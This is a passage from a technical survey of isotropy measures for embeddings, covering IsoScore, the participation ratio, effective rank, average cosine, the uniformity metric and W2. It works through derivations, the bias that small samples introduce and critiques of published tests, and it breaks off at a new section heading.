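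Roy and Vetterli illustrate their measure with the covariance matrix of two highly correlated variables, which has rank 2 but an effective rank slightly above 1. Their interpretation of effective rank also fits the covariance matrix better than the embedding matrix. They take $R$ independent random vectors whose variances along the principal directions are the $\sigma_k$, and multiply their components together. As $R$ grows, the number of coefficients needed to describe the product with vanishing error grows like the effective rank to the power $R$, so the effective rank is the average number of significant dimensions per vector. This describes the embeddings only if the $\sigma_k$ are the embeddings' own variances, as they are when $A=C$. If $A$ is the embedding matrix, the $\sigma_k$ are proportional to standard deviations, and the interpretation applies to a different, more even cloud.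 Using the embedding matrix can still help to notice faint directions, but it gives a poor count of the dimensions that hold most of the variance.

### How IsoScore works

Rudman and colleagues' IsoScore is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the eigenvalues are from being equal. The algorithm has six steps, shown here with the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1:

1. Rotate the cloud onto its principal components, keeping all $d$ of them. This removes the correlations between coordinates.
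2. Collect the variances of the new coordinates, which are the eigenvalues, in a vector $\lambda$.
3. Rescale the vector to length $\sqrt d$, the length of a vector of $d$ ones: $\hat\lambda=\sqrt d\,\lambda/\|\lambda\|$. The example becomes 1.71, 0.85, 0.43, 0.43.
4. Measure the distance to the vector of ones and divide by the largest possible distance. This gives the isotropy defect, $\delta=\|\hat\lambda-\mathbf 1\|/\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}$, which is 0.54 here.
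5. Convert the defect into a fraction of dimensions used, $\phi=(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d))^2/d^2$, here 0.73.
6. Stretch the result so that the lowest possible value is 0 instead of $1/d$: $\text{IsoScore}=(d\phi-1)/(d-1)$, here 0.64.

Most of this cancels. Both $\hat\lambda$ and $\mathbf 1$ have squared length $d$, so

$$\|\hat\lambda-\mathbf 1\|^2=2d-2\sum_k\hat\lambda_k=2d-2\sqrt d\,\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k}{\|\lambda\|}=2\left(d-\sqrt{d\cdot\mathrm{PR}}\right).$$

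The last step uses the fact that $\sum_k\lambda_k/\|\lambda\|$ is the square root of the participation ratio. Dividing by $2(d-\sqrt d)$ gives $\delta^2$, so $\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)=d-\sqrt{d\cdot\mathrm{PR}}$. Substituting this into step 5 leaves $\phi=\mathrm{PR}/d$, and step 6 then gives

$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1}.$$

For the example, this gives $(2.91-1)/3=0.64$, as before. The formula also reproduces the table that Rudman and colleagues give for nine dimensions. With $k$ equal variances and the rest zero, the participation ratio is $k$ and the score is $(k-1)/8$, which is 0 for one dimension, 0.125 for two, and so on up to 1 for nine. For a two-dimensional cloud with variances 3 and 1, they estimate that the points use 1.6105 dimensions, and the participation ratio is 1.6. Their figures come from random points, so small differences are expected.

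The running example has an IsoScore of $(32-1)/127=31/127$, or about 0.24, close to the fraction of dimensions it fills. IsoScore and the participation ratio always rank sets of embeddings identically in a space of fixed dimension $d$, but their rankings can differ when $d$ varies. A participation ratio of 100 corresponds to an IsoScore of 0.78 in 128 dimensions and 0.05 in 2,048. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes the proportion of dimensions from their number, and multiplies IsoScore by the model's dimension to convert the proportion to a number.

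The table below puts three spectra through every measure. The last column is the cloud in which one direction has half the variance.

| | Eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 | Partial set | One dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions available | 4 | 128 | 128 |
| Condition number | 4 | infinite | 127 |
| Variance explained by the top component | 50% | 3.1% | 50% |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 32 | 3.97 |
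| Effective rank, covariance matrix | 3.36 | 32 | 22.5 |
| Effective rank, embedding matrix | 3.83 | 32 | 113.5 |
| IsoScore | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The cloud with one dominant direction has an IsoScore a tenth of the partial set's, even though the cloud has no empty dimensions and the partial set has 96. Removing the dominant direction would raise the cloud's score from 0.02 to 0.99, but removing directions from the partial set would not fill its empty dimensions. A low IsoScore can therefore mean either that dimensions are missing or that a few directions are much stronger than the rest, and the sorted spectrum shows which.

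### The six tests

Rudman and colleagues argued for IsoScore by listing six properties that an isotropy measure should have and testing five measures on artificial point clouds, most with 100,000 points. The five measures were IsoScore, the partition score, one minus the absolute average cosine similarity of random pairs, the variance explained by the top components, and an estimate of intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface that the data lie on, even if that surface is curved. A circle in a plane has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2.

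| The score should | IsoScore | Average cosine | Partition score | Intrinsic dimension | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ignore the mean | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 2. Ignore the overall variance | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 3. Fall towards 0 as one variance grows | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 4. Ignore rotation | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
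| 5. Rise linearly with the number of dimensions used | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 6. Remain stable when part of the data is extreme | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. For the second test, the appendix describes a five-dimensional cloud with a mean of 3 in every coordinate, while the main text describes a mean of zero. Multiplying every vector by the same number leaves all cosines unchanged, so average cosine similarity can fail this test only if the mean stays fixed while the spread around it changes, which repeats the first test. The partition score's failure in the fourth test depends on the questionable rotation results described in the previous section.

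For the sixth test they combined 1,000 points on a line in three dimensions with a growing number of points from a round Gaussian cloud. They wanted the score to rise from 0 to 1 and to reach 0.5 when the two groups are the same size. If the cloud has variance 1 in each direction and the line has variance $s$, an equal mixture has eigenvalues $(1+s)/2$, $1/2$ and $1/2$. Its IsoScore is 0.5 only if $s=3$, which gives the line and the cloud the same total variance. Even with matched total variances, an equal mixture in $d$ dimensions scores $3/(d+3)$, which is only 0.02 in 128 dimensions. The 0.5 criterion therefore depends on the example being three-dimensional, and IsoScore doesn't generally measure what fraction of the points are spread evenly.

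Rudman and colleagues concluded that IsoScore was the only available measure that worked, but they tested neither the participation ratio nor the effective rank. When rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the participation ratio is identical to IsoScore, so it must pass the same tests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* traces the participation ratio back to 1970. The effective rank of the covariance matrix, rescaled in the same way, has the first five properties by definition. On the equal mixture with $s=3$, it gives 0.69 instead of 0.5. The tests are good reasons to use a summary of the whole spectrum, but not to prefer IsoScore to other such summaries.

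In the same paper, Rudman and colleagues ran a collection of Wikipedia articles through GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT and used IsoScore to score the token embeddings in every layer. All scores were below 0.18. Earlier work based on average cosine similarity had found that isotropy declines in deeper layers, but IsoScore showed no significant decline. Mohamed and colleagues later found similar scores in speech models, from nearly 0 to 0.18.

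Rudman and colleagues also wrote that GPT and GPT-2 embeddings do not evenly use even a single dimension. This cannot be literally true, because the participation ratio is at least 1 for any cloud with some variance. These models have 768 dimensions, so a score of 0.18 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 139, and a score of 0.01 to nearly 9. The low scores also do not show that dimensions are empty. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, a later paper by Rudman and Eickhoff, describes language-model representations as dominated by a few "outlier dimensions" with very high variance. This pattern resembles the last column of the table more than the partial set.

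### Why small samples look collapsed

All these measures use the covariance matrix of a sample, and a small sample makes a cloud look less isotropic than it is. Even if the true eigenvalues are all equal, the sample's eigenvalues are not. By the Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory, a high-dimensional isotropic cloud sampled with four points per dimension has eigenvalues that range from about 0.25 to 2.25 times the true value. With one point per dimension, the range is 0 to 4 times.

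For the participation ratio, a short calculation gives the size of the error. Take $n$ independent unit vectors from a distribution with zero mean and covariance matrix $C$, and let $M=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ be the sample estimate of $C$. The trace of $M$ is 1 because every vector has length 1, so

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}(M)}=\mathrm{tr}(M^2)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n(z_i\cdot z_j)^2 .$$

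The right-hand side is the mean squared inner product over all ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself. For two independent vectors, the expected squared inner product is $\mathrm{tr}(C^2)$, which is 1 divided by the true participation ratio. In a sample, $n$ of the $n^2$ pairs consist of a vector and itself, and their inner product is always 1. The expected value is therefore

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}(\text{sample})}\right]=\frac1n+\left(1-\frac1n\right)\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} .$$

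When random variation in the sample value is small, as it usually is in high dimensions, this can be rearranged as

$$\mathrm{PR}(\text{sample})\approx\frac{n\cdot\mathrm{PR}}{n+\mathrm{PR}-1}.$$

With 256 samples of a perfectly isotropic cloud in 256 dimensions, the result is $65{,}536/511$, or about 128. Half the dimensions appear to be missing only because the sample is small. Effective rank also underestimates the dimension, but by less. For the same sample, random-matrix theory gives an effective rank of about 155 from the covariance matrix and about 206 from the embedding matrix.

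The next table applies the formula to the running example.

| Samples | Full set, PR | Full set, IsoScore | Partial set, PR | Partial set, IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25.8 | 0.20 | 16.3 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 64.3 | 0.50 | 25.8 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 102.6 | 0.80 | 30.2 | 0.23 |
| 2,048 | 120.5 | 0.94 | 31.5 | 0.24 |
| True value | 128 | 1 | 32 | 0.24 |

A sample of 32 from the full set and a sample of 128 from the partial set give the same score, so researchers should compare scores only at the same sample size. Even then, the comparison is biased, because the error is larger for the more isotropic cloud. At 128 samples, the full set appears to have 2.5 times as many dimensions as the partial set, when it has four times as many.

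*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* advises using many more points than there are dimensions. The formula suggests a more precise rule, which is that $n$ must be at least nine times the true participation ratio to estimate it within 10%. An embedding with 768 coordinates but a participation ratio of 10 needs only about 90 samples, while one that is isotropic in 768 dimensions needs about 6,900. The larger sample is safer because the true ratio is unknown beforehand.

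The calculation assumes independent samples and vectors of equal length. Mohamed and colleagues computed IsoScore from 250,000 frames of speech, which would be ample if the frames were independent. But the frames came from only 40 speakers, and neighbouring frames sound alike. Several altered copies of one image also provide less information than the same number of different images. If the vectors differ widely in length, the longest ones dominate the self-pairs, and the error grows.

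### Correcting the error

For unit vectors with zero mean, the remedy is to average the squared inner products over distinct pairs only and take the reciprocal. This recovers 256 dimensions on average for the 256 samples above. Chun and colleagues generalise the idea to vectors of any length and an unknown mean. They write the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of activations, and drop every term in which the same input appears twice by coincidence. Each average is then correct in expectation, but the ratio of the two keeps a small bias, which they found negligible except in very small samples.

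Their version also covers brain recordings, in which researchers observe only some of the neurons. There the sample value follows

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}(\text{sample})}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1{\mathrm{PR}},$$

with $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded neurons. For a trained network, all the coordinates are available and only the correction for inputs matters. Chun and colleagues confirmed this on Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 coordinates per layer, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for inputs alone worked as well as the full correction, while correcting for neurons alone did no better than the ordinary estimate. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low in every layer. It did preserve the overall pattern across layers, a rise towards the middle and then a fall, though it hid finer differences.

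Noise has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's vector over many contexts. Variation between contexts leaves some noise in the average, which adds roughly the same variance in every direction and pulls the participation ratio up towards the full dimension. For example, adding 1 to each of the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 raises the ratio from 2.91 to 3.43. The variance between contexts differed by a factor of 700 across the training runs the paper compares, so the error could not cancel out of the comparison. The paper therefore splits the contexts into two halves, computes a vector for each token from each half, and uses the covariance between the two sets. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average it contributes nothing to this covariance.

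### IsoScore* and shrinkage

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* introduced IsoScore* because its authors wanted to use isotropy as a penalty during training, where each step processes only a small batch. Their solution is shrinkage, which mixes the covariance matrix $\Sigma_X$ of the batch with the covariance matrix $\Sigma_S$ of a much larger sample:

$$\Sigma_\zeta=(1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X+\zeta\,\Sigma_S,\qquad 0<\zeta<1 .$$

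The remaining steps are those of IsoScore, applied to the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_\zeta$. With $\zeta=0$ the score is the ordinary IsoScore of the batch. (This is how the paper's algorithm defines $\zeta$. A formula in its running text swaps the two weights, so anyone who reuses a published value of $\zeta$ should check which version the code follows.)

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* tests the method on a 768-dimensional Gaussian cloud with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in the first four dimensions and 1 in the other 764. The true score is about 0.87. By the sample-size formula, a batch of 700 points would score about 0.44 without shrinkage. Mixing in the covariance matrix of the larger sample, which had 75,000 points, made the estimates much more stable, even for a batch of 700.

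If the batch and the larger sample are independent, shrinkage multiplies the batch's error term $1/n$ by $(1-\zeta)^2$. At $\zeta=0.2$, about two thirds of the error remains, and the 700 points would score around 0.54. At $\zeta=0.8$, only 4% remains, and the score would be about 0.83. The improvement comes almost entirely from the larger sample, so IsoScore* cannot measure isotropy accurately from a few points alone. $\Sigma_S$ also becomes outdated as training changes the embeddings, so the paper recomputes it after every pass through the data. When there is no larger sample, the paper instead adds a multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma_X$, but this makes any cloud look more isotropic. For a network that has finished training, using a larger sample or the distinct-pairs correction is simpler.

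### What to state alongside a score

A paper should state whether the embeddings come from before or after the projector. It should also give the value of $d$, since IsoScore depends on it.

A paper should state whether the mean was subtracted from its embeddings. If the full set moves one unit away from the origin, its uncentred participation ratio falls from 128 to 3.9, although the variance is still equal in every direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* centres its embeddings for this reason.

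Multiplying all embeddings by the same number doesn't change these scores, but scaling each embedding to length 1 does, because it reduces the influence of the longest vectors. Scaling each coordinate to unit variance also changes the spectrum and makes the result depend on the choice of axes.

A paper should report the number of embeddings, how many independent inputs they came from, and any correction for sample size. These details matter most for scores computed on training batches. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) compares the effective rank of image encoders trained with batches of 1 to 64 images. A covariance matrix computed from 64 embeddings has rank at most 63, so this comparison needs a larger evaluation set of the same size for every encoder.

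**Convention.** "Effective rank" should come with the name of the matrix, covariance or embedding, whose singular values went into it.

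## Estimating isotropy from similarities between pairs

Average cosine similarity and the uniformity metric are computed by averaging over pairs of embeddings, without the covariance matrix. This makes them easy to compute, but neither is a good measure of how many dimensions the embeddings use.

### The narrow cone

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector changes from one sentence to another in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The sentences came from the SemEval similarity tasks, where the same words appear in many contexts. How to interpret the similarity between two occurrences of a word depends on how similar random words are. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" would suggest that context matters little if random words had a much lower average similarity, but would be a large change if their average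 were 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore computed a baseline for each layer, the average cosine similarity among 1,000 randomly chosen word occurrences.

The baseline was far above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and suggested that this is inherent to giving words context-dependent vectors, or at least a by-product of it.

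To judge whether a cosine is high, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares it with the cosines of random pairs from an isotropic Gaussian cloud centred on the origin. These average 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.25 in 16 dimensions and 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of BERT and GPT-2. By that standard, the cosines in language models are extreme. Average cosine is still in use. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports values of 0.93 to 0.97 for DeBERTa, a general language model, and 0.3 to 0.5 for SBERT, a model tuned for comparing sentences.

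### What the average cosine measures

Scale every embedding to length one, so that cosines become dot products. Their average over all ordered pairs is then the squared length of the mean vector, as the first section noted:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}z_i\cdot z_j=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i z_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac1N\sum_j z_j\Big)=\|\bar z\|^2 .$$

The average cosine therefore measures how strongly the embeddings share a direction, but not how their variance is spread across dimensions. (Excluding each vector's pair with itself changes the average to $(N\|\bar z\|^2-1)/(N-1)$, which is nearly the same for large $N$.) If the average is 0.6, the mean vector has length 0.77, so a typical embedding is about 39° from the mean direction. The remaining 0.4 is variance, which could be spread across all the other dimensions or lie along one.

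Average cosine similarity can overstate or understate isotropy, as two clouds from the first section show. The two opposite points average 0, which would indicate perfect isotropy, and the round disc far from the origin averages 0.99, which would indicate almost none. Rudman and colleagues give a less artificial example, a centred Gaussian cloud with variances 75 and 1. Its average cosine also indicates perfect isotropy, but they estimate that the cloud uses only 1.03 of its two dimensions.

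An offset from the origin is enough to explain why GPT-2's vectors lie in a cone. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages each token's vectors over its contexts and measures how far these averages lie from their common centre. The ratio $r$ of this distance to the length of the centre vector is about 0.8 in early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last. If the deviations are roughly perpendicular to the centre vector and to each other, the average cosine is $1/(1+r^2)$, which gives 0.61 for the early and middle layers and 0.92 for the last. These values are close to Ethayarajh's.

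### Centring and sampling noise

A shared direction does not necessarily make embeddings worse. *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026) models each embedding as a fixed unit vector with weight $\rho$ plus an individual part perpendicular to it. The average cosine is then $\rho^2$, and the cosine of any pair is

$$\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the individual parts. Changing $\rho$ shifts and compresses all the similarities but keeps their order, so an exact search returns the same results. An approximate search can still suffer if it sorts vectors into buckets by direction, because most of them end up in the same bucket.

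Subtracting the mean usually brings the average cosine close to 0, but not always, because cosine similarity rescales each vector after the subtraction. For example, one embedding at 9 on a line and nine at −1 have a mean of 0, but rescaling moves the first to 1 and leaves the others at −1, so the average cosine is 0.64. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* is therefore not quite right in stating that the average cosine is close to 0 for any distribution with zero mean. The statement does hold if the cloud is symmetric about its mean or all the centred vectors have the same length. In those cases, a low average cosine after centring is not evidence of isotropy.

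Some papers add a second score based on the covariance. For example, *The Shape of Learning* (2023) pairs average cosine with the share of variance along the top principal component. The second score is useful only because the paper centres the embeddings before computing it. For uncentred unit vectors, the top component's share of the total squared length is at least the average cosine, so a shared direction inflates both.

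Rudman and colleagues found much lower average cosines in language models than earlier studies had. They attribute the difference to sampling noise, since they used 250,000 pairs and some earlier studies used as few as 1,000. But noise cannot explain a large gap. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in the text or the choice of words are more plausible explanations.

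### A few coordinates can dominate cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce the high average cosines. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they split the average over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens into 768 contributions. They deleted the coordinates that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the rest explained.

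| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top 1 | Variation explained without the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 99% | 95% |

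They call these coordinates "rogue dimensions". A coordinate can dominate in two ways. If it is large but nearly constant, it raises every cosine by about the same amount and hardly affects which pairs are most similar. The top coordinate of GPT-2 is close to this case, since the other coordinates still explain 82% of the variation in cosine similarity after it is removed. If a coordinate has a mean near zero and a huge variance, the average cosine stays low, but that coordinate largely decides which pairs look similar. Average cosine does not detect this second case, which is the one that makes a cloud anisotropic.

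Centring removes a coordinate's constant offset but does not reduce its variance. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by comparing cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Centring improved the match in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates vary most. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, gave the best match overall. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the rogue coordinates to zero barely changed the models' predictions.

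Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates. This fairly describes the narrow cone, but a coordinate with far more variance than the others is real anisotropy under the covariance definition. Such coordinates also affect newer models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders with up to seven billion parameters. In the nine encoders where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, a measure that uses only the rank order of the coordinates beat cosine by 0.053 in correlation with the correct labels. Removing the top directions nearly closed this gap. In the other ten encoders, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.001 on average.

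### The uniformity metric

Wang and Isola proposed a score that responds to more than the mean, to accompany their proof that contrastive loss favours evenly spread embeddings. For unit-length embeddings, with their parameter $t$ at its usual value of 2, it is

$$U=\log\,\mathbb E\left[e^{-2\|z_i-z_j\|^2}\right],$$

where the average runs over random pairs. Two identical embeddings contribute 1, two perpendicular ones $e^{-4}\approx0.018$, and two opposite ones $e^{-8}\approx0.0003$. Lower values mean a more even spread. Wang and Isola prove that even coverage of the whole sphere is the only distribution with the lowest possible value, and that $U=0$ only if all embeddings are the same.

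The squared distance between unit vectors is $2-2s$, where $s$ is their cosine, so $U=-4+\log\mathbb E[e^{4s}]$. When the cosines vary little, this is approximately

$$U\approx-4+4\,\mathrm{mean}(s)+8\,\mathrm{var}(s).$$

*On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) also connects the metric to the similarities of unmatched pairs, and studies their mean and variance separately. The mean term is four times the average cosine. If the embeddings have zero mean, the variance of $s$ is one divided by the participation ratio, by the identity for squared inner products in the previous section. A set that evenly fills $k$ dimensions therefore has $U\approx-4+8/k$.

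This explains why the metric barely reacts to dimensional collapse. It depends on the reciprocal of the number of dimensions, which hardly changes until few are left. For the running example, Wang and Isola's exact formula gives

$$U=-4+\log\left(1+\frac8k+\frac{32}{k(k+2)}+\dots\right),$$

which is −3.94 for the full set and −3.75 for the partial set. Losing 96 of 128 dimensions moves the score by 0.19, less than 5% of the distance to complete collapse at 0. An average cosine of only 0.05 would raise it by about as much.

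### The case for a replacement

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, list four properties that a uniformity score should have. Reordering the embeddings or duplicating all of them should not change the score. Extending every vector with a copy of itself, or with coordinates that are always zero, should make it worse. They prove that Wang and Isola's metric has only the first property, invariance to reordering.

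Some of these failures are more serious than others. Duplicating the embeddings changes the score only because the usual estimate leaves out each embedding's pair with itself. Including those pairs fixes this but adds a bias. With 128 samples from the full set, $U$ would be about −3.61 instead of −3.94, and this error is larger than the effect of losing 96 dimensions. In the copying test, the proof lets the vectors grow to length $\sqrt2$, which makes the score look better. If they were rescaled to length one, copying would leave the score unchanged, but Fang and colleagues require it to get worse.

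The failure with zero coordinates matters most. Extra zeros do not change any distance, so $U$ cannot show how many dimensions the surrounding space has. Fang and colleagues also tested this on isotropic Gaussian vectors scaled to length one, setting a growing fraction of the coordinates to zero. $U$ hardly changed even when 80% were zero, and from 256 dimensions upwards it did not distinguish between losses of 25%, 50% and 75%. The formula also gives similar values for those losses in 256 dimensions (−3.96, −3.94 and −3.88), against a best value of −3.97.

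Their replacement is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's mass has to move to turn it into another. They treat the embeddings as Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, and measure the distance to a Gaussian that approximates even coverage of the sphere:

$$W_2=\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+1+\mathrm{tr}(C)-\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\,\mathrm{tr}(C^{1/2})}.$$

For unit vectors, $\|\mu\|^2+\mathrm{tr}(C)=1$, so the formula simplifies to

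$$W_2=\sqrt{2-\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_k\sqrt{\lambda_k}} .$$

The new score is thus another summary of the covariance spectrum. If the embeddings evenly fill $k$ of $d$ dimensions, $W_2=\sqrt{2-2\sqrt{k/d}}$, which depends only on the fraction of dimensions filled.

| Dimensions filled, out of 128 | Uniformity | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.94 | 0 |
| 64 | −3.88 | 0.77 |
| 32 | −3.75 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −3.08 | 1.22 |
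| 1 (two opposite points) | −0.69 | 1.35 |
| 0 (a single point) | 0 | 1.41 |

Fang and colleagues also added each score to the training losses of existing image methods with 256-dimensional outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, MoCo v2, a contrastive method, had a linear classifier accuracy of 60.27%, which rose to 63.68% with $W_2$ and 61.21% with uniformity. BYOL, which uses no unmatched pairs, rose from 63.66% to 65.16% with $W_2$. Both methods had many singular values near zero without $W_2$ and none with it. Barlow Twins and Zero-CL, which already remove correlations between outputs, gained only 0.28 and 0.05 points, which could be chance. This is consistent with the idea that $W_2$ helps by reversing dimensional collapse.

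In *T-REGS*, Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues (2025) accept the four properties but warn that computing $W_2$ can be numerically unstable. They also note that training methods based on the covariance matrix cannot detect points where embeddings bunch together, a weakness the formula for $W_2$ shares. They instead use the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines between embeddings that connects them all. With 10,000 points in 1,024 dimensions, this length responded to empty coordinates much as $W_2$ did.

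### Every measure on the running example

The table adds two sets of unit vectors to the running example. In one, all embeddings are identical. In the other, each of 129 equally large classes has collapsed to its own corner of a regular simplex. The pairwise and partition scores use uncentred embeddings.

| Measure | Full set | Partial set | Complete collapse | 129 collapsed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
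| Partition score, length 1 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.14 | 0.997 |
| Partition score, length 10 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.000000002 | 0.006 |
| Condition number | 1 | infinite | undefined | 1 |
| Variance explained by the top component | 0.8% | 3.1% | undefined | 0.8% |
| Participation ratio | 128 | 32 | undefined | 128 |
| Effective rank, either matrix | 128 | 32 | undefined | 128 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.24 | undefined | 1 |
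| Average cosine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniformity | −3.94 | −3.75 | 0 | −3.67 |
| $W_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Average cosine, uniformity, $W_2$ and the partition score all detect complete collapse if the mean is not subtracted first. For dimensional collapse, the participation ratio, effective rank, IsoScore and $W_2$ change clearly with the degree of collapse. The condition number shows whether any dimensions are empty but not how many, and the top component's share is useful only if the researcher knows what value to expect. Uniformity and the partition score at length 1 change too little to be reliable, and average cosine does not change at all.

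No measure here identifies class collapse, because none uses labels. Uniformity can hint at it: the 129 collapsed classes score worse than the partial set on uniformity, but perfectly on every covariance-based measure. If $K$ equally large classes collapse to one point each, at least $1/K$ of random pairs coincide, so $U$ cannot fall below $-\log K$. For ten classes that limit is −2.30, and a lower value rules out full class collapse. For 1,000 classes the limit is −6.9, which no set of embeddings can reach, so testing for collapse requires measuring the variance within each class.

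## The view that isotropy marks a healthy representation

The case for isotropy begins with Wang and Isola's proof that, with many unmatched samples, the contrastive loss InfoNCE favors embeddings that cover the sphere evenly, which makes them isotropic. Later papers argue that contrastive training therefore flattens the spectrum of a language model's embeddings, and that isotropic embeddings are best when the downstream task is not yet known.

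### InfoNCE with many negatives

Researchers call the views that the loss pushes away from $z$ its negatives. With one match $z^+$ and $M$ negatives $z_1,\dots,z_M$, the InfoNCE loss for $z$ is

$$-\frac{z\cdot z^+}{\tau}+\log\Big(e^{z\cdot z^+/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{z\cdot z_j/\tau}\Big).$$

Subtracting $\log M$, which does not depend on the network, turns the sum inside the logarithm into an average. As $M$ grows, the match's share of that average vanishes and the negatives' share approaches its expected value. Averaged over all inputs, the loss tends to

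$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\,[z\cdot z^+]\;+\;\mathbb E_c\Big[\log\,\mathbb E_z\big[e^{c\cdot z/\tau}\big]\Big],$$

where $c$, the anchor, is itself an embedding drawn at random. The first part is the alignment term, which is lowest when both views of an image always receive the same embedding. The expectation inside the logarithm is the partition function $Z(c/\tau)$ divided by the number of embeddings. Apart from a constant, the second part is therefore the average of $\log Z(c/\tau)$ over the anchors.

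Wang and Isola prove in three steps that only the uniform distribution on the sphere minimises this second part. They first show that a minimum exists. Second, they show that $Z(c/\tau)$ has the same value at essentially every embedding at a minimum, because otherwise moving some embeddings from crowded places to emptier ones would lower the loss. This condition is not enough by itself, since embeddings split equally between two opposite points also meet it. Third, when $Z$ is constant, the average of its logarithm equals the logarithm of its average, so the problem reduces to minimising the average of $e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}$ over random pairs. For unit vectors, the logarithm of that average is the uniformity metric with $t=1/(2\tau)$, up to a constant, and only the uniform distribution minimises that metric.

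Expanding the exponential shows where isotropy comes in:

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}\big]=1+\frac{\mathbb E[z\cdot z']}{\tau}+\frac{\mathbb E[(z\cdot z')^2]}{2\tau^2}+\dots$$

The first average is the squared length of the mean vector. If the mean is zero, the second is one divided by the participation ratio, so this average is lowest when the embeddings are isotropic. The higher powers penalise unevenness that the covariance matrix does not capture, such as tight clusters. The uniform distribution minimises all of these averages.

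Wang and Isola point out that moving the logarithm inside both expectations leaves only the squared length of the mean, which any distribution with zero mean minimises. The table compares the two versions for sets of unit vectors in 128 dimensions, at a temperature of 0.1.

| Embeddings | Second part of the loss | With the logarithm moved inside |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, even over the sphere | 0.39 | 0 |
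| Partial set, 32 of 128 dimensions | 1.50 | 0 |
| 129 collapsed classes | 5.15 | 0 |
| Two opposite points | 9.31 | 0 |
| Complete collapse | 10 | 10 |

The 129 collapsed classes are perfectly isotropic, yet the loss penalises them more than the partial set, so the result is stronger than a case for isotropy alone. It also connects the loss to the partition score. Arora and colleagues assumed isotropic word vectors to make $Z$ nearly constant, whereas InfoNCE rewards a constant $Z$ directly. At the optimum, $Z$ is the same in every direction and the partition score is 1.

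Wang and Isola also interpret the second part in terms of entropy. For a finite dataset, it equals a constant minus an estimate of the embeddings' entropy, made by placing a smooth bump of probability around each embedding. This supports their description of a uniform distribution as preserving as much information about the data as possible, while the alignment term removes whatever differs between two views of the same image.

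### How close training can get to the limit

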